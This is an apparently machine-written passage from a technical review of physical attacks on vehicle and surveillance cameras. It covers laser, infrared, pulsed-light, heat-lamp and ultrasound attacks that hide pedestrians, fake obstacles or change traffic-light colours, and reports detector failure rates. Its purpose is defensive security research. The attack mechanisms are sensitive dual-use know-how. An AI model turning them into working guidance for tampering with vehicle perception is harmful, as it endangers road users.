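If the exposure lasts 40 units of time, the flash 20 and the delay 10, the flash affects five or six rows, depending on exactly when it begins. An attacker cannot normally mark a single row, because the exposures of neighbouring rows overlap. The camera lengthens the exposure in dim light, so the same flash leaves a taller and brighter stripe at dusk than at noon. Köhler and colleagues derived a more exact version of this formula, and its predictions closely matched the stripes they measured on two cameras.

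Researchers tested eight cameras by placing a printed picture of a busy junction in front of each and pointing a flickering laser at the lens. Stripes appeared in the images from all seven rolling-shutter cameras, which included a webcam, surveillance cameras and a smartphone. No stripes appeared in the images from the eighth, a CCD camera that exposes all its rows at once.

To measure the effect on object detection, the researchers recorded stripes in a dark enclosure and overlaid them on 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, producing about seven million altered frames. They counted an object as hidden if the detector found it in the original frame but output no box in the altered frame that overlapped the original box by more than half. The paper's headline figure is that an attacker can hide up to 75% of objects. With the longest exposure and the longest flashes, up to 90% disappeared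 for SSD, a detector designed for speed, and up to 65% for Faster R-CNN. Many thin stripes hid more objects than a few broad ones with the same total amount of light, and small objects were affected most. This is consistent with fine detail being important for detection, since every stripe adds false edges to the picture.

The stripes were also harder to detect than blinding. Longer flashes made them easier to detect, but even with the longest flashes, a threshold strict enough to raise no false alarms caught only 6.55% of the striped frames, compared with all of the blinded ones. The threshold used a general measure of image similarity, so a detector designed to find horizontal stripes could do better.

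An overlay leaves out some of what a real camera does, such as adjusting its exposure automatically. Both detectors date from the mid-2010s, and the researchers shrank the frames to 640 × 360 pixels. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current car would perform.

The attacker in this scenario cannot see the camera's output, so the stripes land at random heights and may drift from frame to frame. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), which used flickering light to make a network misclassify an object, describes the same problem. If the light and the shutter fall out of sync, the pattern moves to another part of the image and may no longer cause the intended error. Long exposures also blur the stripes together. The attacker can produce only striped patterns in a limited set of translucent colours.

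### Turning a green light red

Yan and colleagues used the stripes to make driving systems misread the colour of a traffic light without hiding the light itself. Many driving systems first find the light in the image and then classify its colour. Hiding the light is of limited use to an attacker, because a car may slow down if its map shows that a light should be there. Changing the colour is more dangerous. A car that mistakes red for green may drive into crossing traffic, and the opposite mistake makes it stop and block the road.

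A tint over the whole picture, or a wide stripe, lowered the detector's confidence that a traffic light was present. A narrow stripe over part of the light could change the colour while barely affecting detection. The researchers searched for effective stripes in simulation, then tested them with real lasers and a real traffic light on two open-source recognition systems and five cameras, one of a type used in Tesla cars. The best average success rate was 86.25% for turning green into red, but only 30% for turning red into green, the error more likely to cause a collision.

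The attack on the moving vehicle affected consecutive frames. This matters because a system that waits for several consistent frames would ignore a single wrong one. However, the researchers had studied the cameras beforehand, and the laser power that worked varied from case to case. They also tested recognition software rather than a production car's full response to a junction, where the car would also have other traffic and the map as evidence.

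Other researchers have pointed a laser at the traffic light itself. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reviews one such attack together with the attacks on the camera. An attack on the light changes the scene rather than the camera's record of it, so it falls outside noise injection.

### Infrared light

All the light in these experiments was visible, so a driver might notice a laser or a flickering lamp. The human eye responds to wavelengths up to about 700 nanometres, but the silicon in a camera sensor also responds to near-infrared light beyond that limit. Most cameras therefore have a filter that blocks infrared, which would otherwise distort the colours. According to *Invisible Reflections* (2024), some autonomous vehicles use cameras without this filter because the extra light helps them detect objects in the dark.

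Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, tested what an attacker could do with infrared lamps. The lamps' light appeared magenta in the camera image, which the researchers attribute to infrared being close to red in wavelength. White balance may also contribute. If the colour filters pass roughly equal amounts of infrared, the higher gains that the camera applies to red and blue will make the light look magenta.

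The researchers put infrared lamps into a small model of a traffic light and placed it in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a red light and, with the strongest lamps, also a stop line. This worked at distances of up to about 10 metres. The model was much smaller than a real traffic light, so the car apparently did not check the size.

In another test, the researchers blinded two of the car's three forward cameras with infrared light and used a drone to shine more lamps at the third. Only one vehicle was ahead, but the display showed a car, a lorry and a pedestrian. The car gave no warning in this test, and warned of a blocked or blinded front camera only when they blinded all three. Having several cameras helped the attacker in one respect, because the system treated the remaining camera as sufficient even though its picture was false.

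The third experiment concerned *simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM), in which a vehicle works out its own movement by following distinctive points from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues placed 74 blinking infrared lamps in an indoor car park, where satellite navigation does not work, and drove a research car through it at 4 to 5 miles per hour. The software selected the lamps because they were the most distinctive points in the picture. But the lamps all looked alike, so it matched a lamp in one frame with a different lamp in the next and calculated movements that never took place. The calculated path closely followed the real one when there were no lamps, but with them it broke into disconnected pieces, one of which led into the sky.

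These results date from 2021 and do not show how Tesla's current cameras and software would respond. The set-ups were also elaborate, and people nearby could have seen the drone or the lamps even if they could not see the infrared light. When the researchers surveyed 200 people, seven could see infrared light at the shorter wavelengths, but none could see it beyond 900 nanometres.

An infrared filter would stop much of this. Wang and colleagues object that it would add 10% to 15% to the cost of each camera and reduce the camera's performance at night. The cost objection is the weaker one, since ordinary cameras already include such filters.

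Researchers have since directed infrared light at road signs. *Invisible Reflections* describes laser light reflected from signs, and *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) also concerns traffic sign recognition.

### Pulsed light and HDR fusion

A street at night contains headlights and unlit kerbs, and no single exposure can capture both well. Temporal HDR fusion therefore combines a short exposure, which preserves the bright areas, with a long one, which preserves the dark areas. It works only if the lighting stays the same between exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) describes FLASH, an attack that exploits this assumption using a pulsed lamp and does not need exact synchronisation with the camera.

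They model the extra light energy $Q_b$ that reaches exposure $b$ as

$$Q_b \propto E \int_{W_b} p(t)\,dt$$

where $E$ is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera, $W_b$ is the period during which exposure $b$ collects light, and $p(t)$ describes the pulses, being 1 when the lamp is fully on and 0 when it is off. For a lamp that is either on or off, the integral is simply the time for which it is on during the exposure.

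Domeke and colleagues look for pulses that make $Q_b$ differ between exposures. But steady light also puts more energy into a longer exposure, which the camera can correct for by dividing each value by the exposure time. Pulses cause problems when the energy they add is not proportional to the exposure time.

A toy example in arbitrary units shows the difference between a steady lamp and a pulsed one. A dark road produces 2 units of signal per unit of time. The camera takes a short exposure of length 1 and a long one of length 16. The steady lamp adds 4 units per unit of time. The pulsed lamp is four times as strong but is on for only a quarter of the time, and all its pulses happen to miss the short exposure.

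| Lighting | Short exposure | Long exposure | Road brightness estimated from the short exposure | Road brightness estimated from the long exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 2 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady lamp | 2 + 4 = 6 | 32 + 64 = 96 | 6 | 6 |
| Pulsed lamp | 2 + 0 = 2 | 32 + 64 = 96 | 2 | 6 |

Both lamps add 64 units to the long exposure. Under the steady lamp, both exposures show a brighter road, but under the pulsed lamp, the brightness they indicate differs by a factor of three. A camera that relies on the long exposure will make the road too bright. If it rejects the long exposure, it is left with a weak, noisy signal of 2, and the road may turn almost black. Manufacturers keep their fusion methods secret, so Domeke and colleagues could observe only the finished pictures and could not confirm which of these happened inside a particular camera.

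### What pulsed light did to seven cameras

The researchers tested seven cameras in a dim room with the lamp 2 metres away. They recorded each camera's output under four conditions: no lamp, a steady lamp, a lamp flashing at random frequencies, and FLASH. They set the steady lamp to the same brightness as the FLASH lamp, measured at the camera, so any difference between the two should come from the timing rather than the amount of light. The comparison with random flashing tests whether any flashing would have the same effect.

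A frame counts as extremely darkened if it is at least 80% darker than the matching recording under the control lighting.

| Camera | Median brightness change against steady light | Extremely darkened frames against steady light | Extremely darkened frames against random flashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | 0% | 8.0% |
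| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | −41.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The Wyze security camera often went dark, and the iPhone alternated between dark and bright frames. Three other cameras mostly became brighter. The onn camera changed little overall but lost almost half the contrast between a test target and its background.

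The darkening is smaller than the percentages suggest, because they are relative to a scene that the control lamp had brightened. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without a lamp, 68.2 under steady light, 81.5 under random flashing and 9.0 under FLASH. The attack made the picture about a fifth darker than it would have been with no lamp. The camera's software also reacted to the darkness, switching on its spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten FLASH trials but in none of the ten trials with steady light or the ten with random flashing.

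The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera complicates the explanation. It ran without HDR, so it had no conflicting exposures of different lengths to combine, yet 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light, and 30.3% were at least 50% darker than under random flashing. Its median brightness fell by 41.5% in one comparison and rose by 269.4% in the other. Domeke and colleagues accept that strong pulsed light can disturb cameras without HDR, but argue that the most extreme darkening appeared on cameras with it. The darkening could also have other causes. For example, a frame exposed between two pulses would be dark on any camera, particularly if automatic exposure had just reacted to the lamp. Because the tests used only one camera as the non-HDR baseline, they cannot show how much of the effect comes from fusion.

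### FLASH and a parked car

Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, an add-on device with its own cameras that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was stationary outdoors, with the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red path when an object stood in the way, but it displayed neither under FLASH.

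The lamp's effect on the recorded images depended on the object. The image region containing a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23.0% of the frames, and in the worst frame the cone lost 90.8% of its contrast with the background. In most frames, however, the lamp made the cone brighter, with a median increase of 234.2%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian also became brighter and never met the threshold for severe darkening. The pedestrian gained contrast, although glare and a dark horizontal band hid part of the road. A rolling shutter also tends to produce bands of this shape, so HDR fusion may not be the only cause.

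The researchers saw OpenPilot's display but not its internal state, so the experiment does not show that the software failed to detect anything. A missing path could mean that it had lost track of the road or that it had recognised a bad image and withheld its plan. The car never moved, so the test did not involve steering or braking.

Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulation, it was strongest at night, at about 2 metres, with the lamp aimed straight at the camera, and it weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres. At 4 metres, a tenfold increase in lamp power raised the simulated darkening at night from 15.1% to 80.2%, but under daytime lighting the same increase changed the picture's brightness by only 0.7% to 3.5%. In tests on the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 levels at 2 metres to 12.6 at 8 metres, and moderate room lighting almost eliminated the change.

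FLASH probably does not transfer directly to sensors that capture bright and dark areas at the same time, for example with two photodiodes of different sensitivity in each pixel. For cameras that take successive exposures, Domeke and colleagues suggest rejecting any exposure that contradicts the others before combining the rest.

### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the long-wave infrared radiation that warm objects such as people, animals and engines emit. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the lenses are made of materials such as germanium. Its wavelength is more than ten times that of the near-infrared light that silicon sensors detect, so the cameras use tiny heat-sensitive elements instead of photodiodes. They work in complete darkness, and they work better in fog than ordinary cameras do. Companies such as Zoox and Nuro have added them to their vehicles.

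*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie et al., 2026), presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, describes three weaknesses in how thermal cameras process images. The University of Florida (2026) announced the findings in March. Earlier attacks on thermal detection mostly changed how a person looked to the camera, at first with active heat sources and later with passive patches (Hu et al., 2026). Bhupathiraju and colleagues instead used a heat lamp to disturb the camera's own processing, which can hide a pedestrian who carries nothing and has no part in the attack.

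**Hiding a pedestrian.** A thermal camera measures thousands of intensity levels but usually outputs only 256. Many cameras use *plateau equalisation* to decide how to divide up the 256 levels. This method limits the share that goes to the most common temperatures, which leaves more for everything else. If no temperature is common enough to reach the limit, the method has nothing to redistribute and simply scales the whole range evenly. Bhupathiraju and colleagues model the output for a pixel of intensity $I$ as

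$$I_{\text{eq}} = \alpha \, \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}} \times 255$$

where $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest intensities in the image and $\alpha$ is a constant for the camera.

If $\alpha$ is 1 and intensities in a street scene range from 1,000 to 2,000, a pedestrian at 1,800 receives an output value of 204 and the wall behind, at 1,400, receives 102. When a heat lamp with an intensity of 9,000 comes into view, the range becomes eight times as wide, and these values fall to about 26 and 13. The difference between the pedestrian and the wall shrinks from 102 levels to about 13, even though the pedestrian's body is as warm as before.

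In the laboratory, a pedestrian's output value fell by 91% with the lamp 2 metres from the camera and by 50% at 20 metres. The drop was the same wherever the pedestrian stood in the picture, as the formula predicts. The attack works only in scenes where the scaling is already close to even. With a plateau limit of 2,500, 19% of the images in a driving dataset from the camera maker FLIR met this condition, as did 35% and 61% in two other datasets. More images met it at higher limits.

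The researchers then added the effect to the FLIR images and ran three detectors on them. With a hot enough lamp, mean average precision (mAP) for pedestrians fell below 0.1 at every distance tested, from 0.35 for YOLOv5, 0.30 for YOLOv8 and 0.73 for Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives a smaller mean drop of 50%, presumably because it averages over more conditions. Two networks that combine thermal and ordinary images lost 45%, so the ordinary camera did not make up for the thermal one. YOLOv8 declined more gradually than the others. The researchers suspect this is because its training included images with altered brightness and contrast. If so, better training might recover part of the loss.

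**False obstacles that remain after the heat has gone.** The readings of the heat-sensitive elements drift as the camera warms up or cools down, so every few minutes the camera estimates an error for each pixel and subtracts it from later images. If a hot object is in view during this calibration, the camera treats some of its heat as error. If it overestimates the error by 15 levels in one area, it keeps subtracting those 15 levels after the object has gone, and a patch of road that should have a value of 50 appears as 35. This dark shape persists until the next calibration.

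The false shape in the image matches the heat source, so a source shaped like a person leaves a false pedestrian. The shape becomes stronger the longer the source stays in view before the calibration. In the laboratory measurements, the source was only 50 centimetres from the camera. An attacker could remove the source and leave before a detector reports the obstacle, which would make the cause hard to identify because investigators would find nothing hot.

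Radiation from a hot object can also reflect inside a thermal camera's lens and create a ghost, a second image of the object on the opposite side of the picture. This ghost keeps the shape of the heat source, whereas a ghost in an ordinary camera takes the shape of the lens aperture, often a polygon. An attacker can therefore create a false pedestrian where there is no heat. The ghost disappears when its source does, unlike the shape left by a bad calibration. Hiding real pedestrians also makes a ghost harder to see, because the even scaling that makes them fade makes the ghost fade too.

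In driving tests at up to 40 kilometres an hour, the highest failure rate for pedestrian detection was 100%, and the highest success rate for creating false obstacles was 91%. These rates measure what the detectors reported, not whether a car braked or swerved. A driver would not see the radiation, and the researchers estimate that people would not feel the warmth more than about a metre away. The lamp itself is visible, though, and while it is in view it is by far the brightest spot in the thermal image.

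## Sound that blurs the image

Light and radio waves add an unwanted signal to the pixels. Sound can instead blur the picture by causing the camera's image stabilisation to move the lens. Phones, sports cameras and drones use stabilisation to keep their pictures sharp.

### How stabilisation works

If a camera moves during an exposure, light from each point of the scene falls on several pixels in turn and the picture blurs. To cancel the motion, the camera measures its rotation with a gyroscope and often its acceleration with an accelerometer.

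*Optical stabilisation* shifts the lens or the image sensor in the opposite direction to the camera's movement, so the picture stays still on the pixels. *Mechanical stabilisation* turns the whole camera on a motorised mount called a gimbal, which is standard on camera drones. *Electronic stabilisation* corrects the frames in software. Some cameras combine these methods.

All three depend on the motion sensor being accurate. If the gyroscope registers a rotation that didn't happen, the stabiliser adjusts a picture that was already steady.

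### From a sound to a false correction

Each of these motion sensors contains a microscopic mass on springs. Movement displaces the mass, and a circuit measures the displacement. Like a playground swing, the mass has a natural frequency at which small, regular pushes build up into a large oscillation. Sound close to that frequency makes the mass oscillate even when the camera is still. Researchers had already used this effect against drones' flight sensors when Ji, Cheng and colleagues applied it to cameras in *Poltergeist* (2021). They also played white noise, speech and various tones at the same volume, but none of these could control the sensor's output.

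No stabiliser could follow a vibration that fast. The vibration still causes trouble because the sensor's electronics read the position of the mass far less often than it oscillates. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the mass oscillates 1,001 times a second and the electronics take 100 readings a second. The mass completes 10.01 oscillations between readings, so each reading finds it a hundredth of a cycle further on. Together the readings describe a gentle sway that repeats once a second. This effect is called *aliasing*, and the apparent frequency is

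$$f_a = |f - n f_s|$$

where $f$ is the true frequency, $f_s$ the number of readings per second, and $n$ the whole number that makes the result smallest. If the mass oscillated exactly 1,000 times a second, every reading would find it in the same position. The output would be constant, as if the camera were turning steadily.

The stabiliser responds to the false motion by moving the lens the other way. This shifts the image across the pixels during the exposure and blurs the frame. The stabiliser still corrects real shaking, because the false reading is added to the true one.

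The kind of blur depends on which reading is false. A false sideways acceleration smears the picture along a line, a false forward acceleration smears it towards or away from the centre, and a false roll smears it along arcs. For the sideways case, Ji and colleagues calculate the length of the smear as

$$L = \frac{F a T^2}{2u}$$

where $F$ is the focal length, $a$ the false acceleration, $T$ the exposure time and $u$ the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure time makes the smear four times as long, so a camera should be more vulnerable at dusk than at noon. The formula assumes a stabiliser that cancels the measured motion perfectly. Real ones are more complicated, and a lens can move only so far.

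Electronic stabilisation probably responds differently. Software that corrects a frame after exposure would shift or distort it in response to a false reading, but could not smear light the pixels have already collected. The phone in the *Poltergeist* experiments used both optical and electronic stabilisation, so the results do not separate their effects.

### Blur as a convolution

A blurred picture is the average of many copies of the sharp one, each displaced by a different amount. In mathematical terms it is the *convolution* of the sharp picture $X$ with the path of the motion:

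$$B(i,j) = \sum_{a,b} h(a,b)\, X(i-a,\, j-b)$$

Here $h(a,b)$, the *point spread function*, is the fraction of the exposure during which the picture was displaced by $a$ pixels in one direction and $b$ in the other. The fractions add up to 1, so blurring moves light around without adding or removing any.

Take a bright vertical edge, such as a thin pole, that is 3 pixels wide. It has a value of 110 against a background of 20, a contrast of 90. During the exposure the picture slides sideways at a steady speed, spreading the light from each pixel evenly over 9 pixels. Even at the centre of the smear, a pixel now receives light from the pole for only 3/9 of the exposure. Its value is 20 + 90 × 3/9 = 50. The contrast has fallen from 90 to 30, a loss of two thirds, and the pole has become a faint band 11 pixels wide:

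| | Pixel values across the pole |
|---|---|
| Sharp | 20, 20, 20, 20, **110, 110, 110**, 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Blurred | 30, 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 40, 30 |

A lorry 100 pixels wide would keep its full contrast in the middle and lose only its sharp outline. Blur degrades small and distant objects most. The effect also depends on the direction of motion, since sideways motion hardly blurs a horizontal line.

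Real blur from sound is less even. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) models the motion as a sine wave. The picture moves slowest at the two turning points and spends most of the exposure near them, so an edge tends to appear twice. *TPatch* also calculates the blur on values proportional to light. Finished pictures compress bright values, which makes a smeared headlamp more conspicuous than the example suggests. If the pole were bright against pure black, losing two thirds of its light would lower its value in the finished picture by only about 40%.

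Blur can hide an object by weakening its outline, but it can also merge unrelated patches into a new shape. In preliminary trials with the detector YOLOv3, Ji and colleagues blurred a picture of a car. The detector's confidence score for the car fell from 0.997 to 0.919 under slight blur, and it missed the car under moderate blur. In another picture, it reported a person, a boat or a car, depending on the blur, in a part of the road scene with nothing to detect. It labelled a second car as a bus under slight vertical blur and as a bottle under slight rotational blur.

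### Poltergeist: hiding, creating and altering objects

For their main simulation, Ji and colleagues took 200 images from each of two driving datasets and searched for a blur that would cause a particular error in each image. The search needed only the detector's output, not its internal workings. They tested YOLOv3, YOLOv4, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and the detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software. Then they mounted a Samsung S20 phone in a car, placed a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from it, and drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. They ran Faster R-CNN on the recordings.

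| Goal | Success in simulation | Success with the phone in a moving car | Range over the four road scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 98.3% | 95.2–100% |
| Create an object | 87.9% | 43.7% | 17.1–75.7% |
| Alter an object's label | 95.1% | 43.1% | 15.0–81.4% |

The simulated success rates for creating and altering objects depend on a loose definition of success. Creating counted as successful if any of six relevant kinds of object appeared, such as a car, a person or a stop sign. For one particular kind, the average success rate was 17% to 46%, depending on the detector and dataset. Cars were the easiest to create, at 58% to 91%, while stop signs appeared in 0.5% to 16.5% of images. Altering one chosen kind of object into another succeeded in 17% to 34% of cases.

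The road test is small. Its 1,800 frames came from 12 five-second videos, one for each goal in each scene, and neighbouring frames are nearly alike. The small sample explains some of the variation in success rates. Turning a car into a bus worked in 81.4% of frames, and turning a traffic light into a person worked in 15.0%. Only hiding objects worked in at least 90% of frames, the threshold for the top continuity grade in the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

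The attacker also needs a lot of preparation. For each video, the researchers photographed the scene, had a server calculate the blur, and then produced it with sound. In traffic, the scene would have changed by then. With the power available, the researchers could induce the same false gyroscope reading from up to 1.1 metres away, but this range test measured only the gyroscope, not detection errors.

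### TPatch: a printed pattern that needs the sound

An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern optimised to make a vision network err when the pattern appears in the picture. An ordinary patch at the roadside affects every passing vehicle, so someone is likely to discover it. Zhu and colleagues designed patches that take effect only when sound has blurred the picture in a certain way, which lets the attacker choose which car to affect.

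In simulation, the patches hid objects in 88.4% of cases and made detectors report nonexistent ones in 91.9%, averaged over YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They changed the label in 85.7% of cases, averaged over eight image classifiers. An attack counted as a success only if the model made the intended error with the blur and gave a correct result without it.

The researchers then fixed a phone to the front of a small autonomous vehicle and drove it towards a patch at 5 kilometres an hour, from about 15 metres away to within 1 or 2 metres. The patch was either a sticker on a real stop sign, meant to hide the sign, or a board 60 centimetres square, meant to appear as a stop sign. Over the best 150 consecutive frames of each run, hiding a sign succeeded in 100% of frames and creating one in 86.4% when the patch had been optimised for the detector in use. For other detectors, the rates were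 98.3% and 64.2%. This measure overstates the attack's success, because the researchers chose the best half of the roughly 300 frames in each run. Still, five seconds of nearly continuous error is long enough for the error to get past a tracker.

In a control test, Zhu and colleagues applied a similar level of sound to the camera without any patch, and the stop sign went undetected in only 3.3% of frames. The attack in *Poltergeist* hid cars and people in 98.3% of frames, but it used a blur calculated for each scene. The stop sign was also large and nearby, which made it easy to recognise. Together, these results suggest that blur from sound does not reliably hide objects by itself, and that success depends heavily on matching the blur to the scene or placing a suitable pattern in the scene.

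The tests covered three positions for the sound source:

| Position of the source | Distance | Hiding | Creating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached near the camera | 5 cm | 100% | 96.7% |
| In a following car | 1 m | 96.0% | 86.7% |
| At the roadside | Up to 6 m | 93.3% | 91.3% |

Six metres is much further than radio interference has reached in comparable experiments, but reaching it took 500 times the power of the device near the camera. The effect faded quickly beyond that. At 7 metres, attempts to hide objects succeeded in 70% of the best 50 frames, and attempts to create them in 48%. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover the 12 metres within range of a roadside source in under a second, or about 26 frames, but the fastest test was at 15 kilometres an hour. The attacker also has to allow for the car's motion, which changes the pitch of the sound reaching the sensor, as with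 a passing siren.

Ordinary driving rarely triggered the patches. Simulated blur from driving at 40 to 60 kilometres an hour in poor light never triggered them, and bumpy roads did so in at most about 2% of frames. The attack worked about equally well in daylight, at dusk and against the light, but the brightest test was at 2,000 lux, far below full sunshine, where exposures would be shorter and the blur weaker.

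People in the car would not hear the ultrasound in these attacks, although a suitable microphone could pick it up. The roadside source was a panel 30 centimetres across, which the researchers admit is noticeable. Anyone who looks at the picture can see the blur, but potholes and darkness can also cause it.

### Which cameras are exposed

The attack makes a camera's stabiliser miscorrect, so it works only on cameras whose stabiliser responds to a motion sensor. *Poltergeist* used a Samsung S20 phone, and *TPatch* used a Samsung S20 and an iPhone 7. Ji and colleagues describe stabilisation as common in autonomous vehicles, but they did not test any vehicle's own camera and conclude that it is "not clear what products today are at risk".

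Sound can also shake a camera directly. In *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026), a webcam without stabilisation filmed 100 photographs on a monitor while low tones shook it. At the most effective pitches, the share of YOLO11's detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10%. The researchers suspect the cause is the autofocus, whose lightweight lens can move freely along its axis.

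This effect is much weaker than those in the phone experiments, and the camera was rigidly fixed to the loudspeaker. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues argue that low tones could work at long range because they travel further than ultrasound, but the team did not test this at a distance. They also counted the boxes the detector drew rather than the objects it missed. The experiment shows that vibration can affect a camera without a stabiliser, but not that someone could exploit this from the roadside.

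### Trackers, gimbals and radar

*Poltergeist* and *TPatch* tested detectors one frame at a time. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* applied simulated acoustic blur to trackers that carry a learned memory of each object from frame to frame. This memory compensates for a single bad frame, but if corrupted, it can carry the error into later frames. The largest drop in a standard tracking score was about 30 points, across a set of attacks that also included direct changes to pixel values. The researchers optimised the simulated blur using knowledge of the tracker's internal workings, which an attacker outside the car would rarely have.

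A false gyroscope reading can make a gimbal turn the whole camera. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) exploits this to attack drones that follow a person or vehicle. Trackers rely on objects moving smoothly between frames, so a sudden drift of the view can make them mistake a similar object nearby for the target. In simulations with two commercial gimbals and five trackers, the drone switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%. In bench and flight tests against a commercial drone, the attack succeeded in 95.5% of attempts. The main scenario, though, requires the attacker to attach a sound source and a motion sensor to the drone beforehand and to track the drone and both targets throughout.

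Ji and colleagues suggested that adding radar or lidar would make the attack harder. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that combine camera and radar data, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. They applied eight disturbances to the camera images, including vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur modelled on *Poltergeist*, and left the radar data intact. Moderate camera disturbances severely degraded both tasks, whereas disturbing the radar instead had smaller effects. The researchers attribute the difference to the networks' heavy reliance on the camera, whose data is far denser than the radar's scattered points.

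## What noisy images do to object detectors and other vision networks

Radio interference, light, heat and sound damage an image in different ways, but the vision network receives only the resulting pixel values. The harm therefore depends on the pattern of the damage, the size of the objects in view and the network itself.

### Why noise disturbs a trained network

A vision network consists of layers of filters. A filter in the first layer multiplies the pixel values in a small window by a set of weights and adds up the results. Training sets these weights, and many first-layer filters end up responding to edges. A simple edge filter has weights of −1 in the left column of a 3×3 window, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right. On a uniform wall, the sum is zero. On a vertical edge where the brightness rises by 10 from left to right, the sum is 3 × 10 = 30.

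Suppose every pixel now also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 20. Six pixels contribute to the sum, so the noise in the filter's output has a standard deviation of 20 × √6, or about 49. That is larger than the filter's response to the edge, and the noise occurs all over the picture. Later layers, which combine these outputs into textures, parts and whole objects, therefore receive false edges mixed with real ones.

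The damage is greatest in the early layers. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal signals of several detectors for clean and pixelated versions of the same pictures. The signals differed clearly in the early layers and overlapped more in the deeper ones. One plausible reason is that deeper layers draw on a larger area of the picture, so some of the errors cancel. The comparison did not include electronic noise, and the detectors were *open-vocabulary* models, which look for whatever objects a text prompt names.

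Noise also produces pictures unlike those in the training data. Few driving datasets, for example, contain a road with purple stripes across it. Training fits a detector's weights to one collection of pictures, so its accuracy on other kinds is not guaranteed. An ordinary detector has no separate measure of how unfamiliar a picture is, so it outputs boxes and scores for the striped road just as it does for a normal one.

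### Independent noise and stripes

Averaging over pixels removes much of the noise if the errors are independent. If an object of 10 × 10 pixels differs from its background by 10 brightness levels, again with noise of 20 per pixel, the average over its 100 pixels has a noise of 20/√100 = 2, so the object is still easy to distinguish. A distant object of only 3 × 3 pixels is harder to distinguish, because its average has a noise of 20/3 ≈ 6.7.

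If all the pixels in a row share the same error, the larger object has only ten independent values, one per row, and the noise in its average is 20/√10 ≈ 6.3. A single stripe that adds 20 to all ten rows shifts the average by the full 20, twice the object's contrast.

A stripe that adds the same amount across the full width of the picture brightens an object and the background on either side of it equally, so the contrast along each row remains and a network could in principle use it. However, the top and bottom of the stripe create strong false edges. Purple stripes also mix up the colour channels instead of adding a constant, which can change the object and its background by different amounts.

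Measurements support part of this reasoning. Pathak and colleagues found that objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels withstood pixelation better than those of at most 32 × 32. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) recommends shrinking noisy images by area averaging before passing them to a YOLO detector, because the detector's own resizing method is more susceptible to noise.

But independent noise can still harm detectors. *OD-VIRAT* (2025) tested detectors on surveillance footage and found that the strongest level of independent noise cut the scores of RetinaNet and Deformable-DETR to about a third. The arithmetic gives the best that averaging could achieve, and a network trained on clean pictures may fall well short of it.

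None of these studies compared stripes with independent noise of equal strength on the same network. The claim that structured noise is worse therefore depends on the arithmetic and on indirect evidence, such as Köhler and colleagues' 2021 finding that many thin stripes of light hid more objects than a few broad ones.

### Missed, invented and mislabelled objects

*Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* tested real interference on street scenes in 2024. The researchers placed a camera on a bridge over a road and photographed each scene twice in quick succession, once with interference and once without. They collected 94 pairs and labelled the people, cars, trucks and buses. They then fine-tuned three detectors on the undisturbed pictures, and excluded by hand any errors that the interference had not caused.

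| Detector | mAP without attack | mAP with attack | Missed objects | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 68.0% | 31.1% | 92 | 38 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.6% | 50.5% | 35 | 3 |
| Co-DETR | 90.3% | 88.4% | 8 | 1 |

All three detectors missed real objects more often than they reported false ones. This is expected because a detector discards every box whose confidence score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, noise that lowers a car's score from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the detector miss the car, whereas a false car appears only if the stripes resemble a car closely enough. The one clear exception was on 85 pictures from *GlitchHiker*, where Faster R-CNN without the further training produced 63 false objects, 45 of them cars, and missed 23 real ones.

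Of YOLOv8's 38 false objects, 34 were trucks. Tracing one example back through the network suggests that it treated large striped areas as features of a truck. Faster R-CNN failed differently. It first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. Under attack, it proposed no region for several objects, so the classification stage never processed them. Most of the objects it missed were people and small cars.

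Co-DETR, a detector built on a transformer (an architecture that relates every part of the picture to every other part), was almost unaffected. That result may overstate its robustness. The published success rates are fractions of all 94 pairs, so the researchers seem to have tested the detectors on the same scenes they had used for the further training. Without that training, Co-DETR was still the most robust of the three, but by a smaller margin. Its mAP fell from 31.6% to 26.8%, a relative loss of 15%, compared with 22% for YOLOv8 and 32% for Faster R-CNN.

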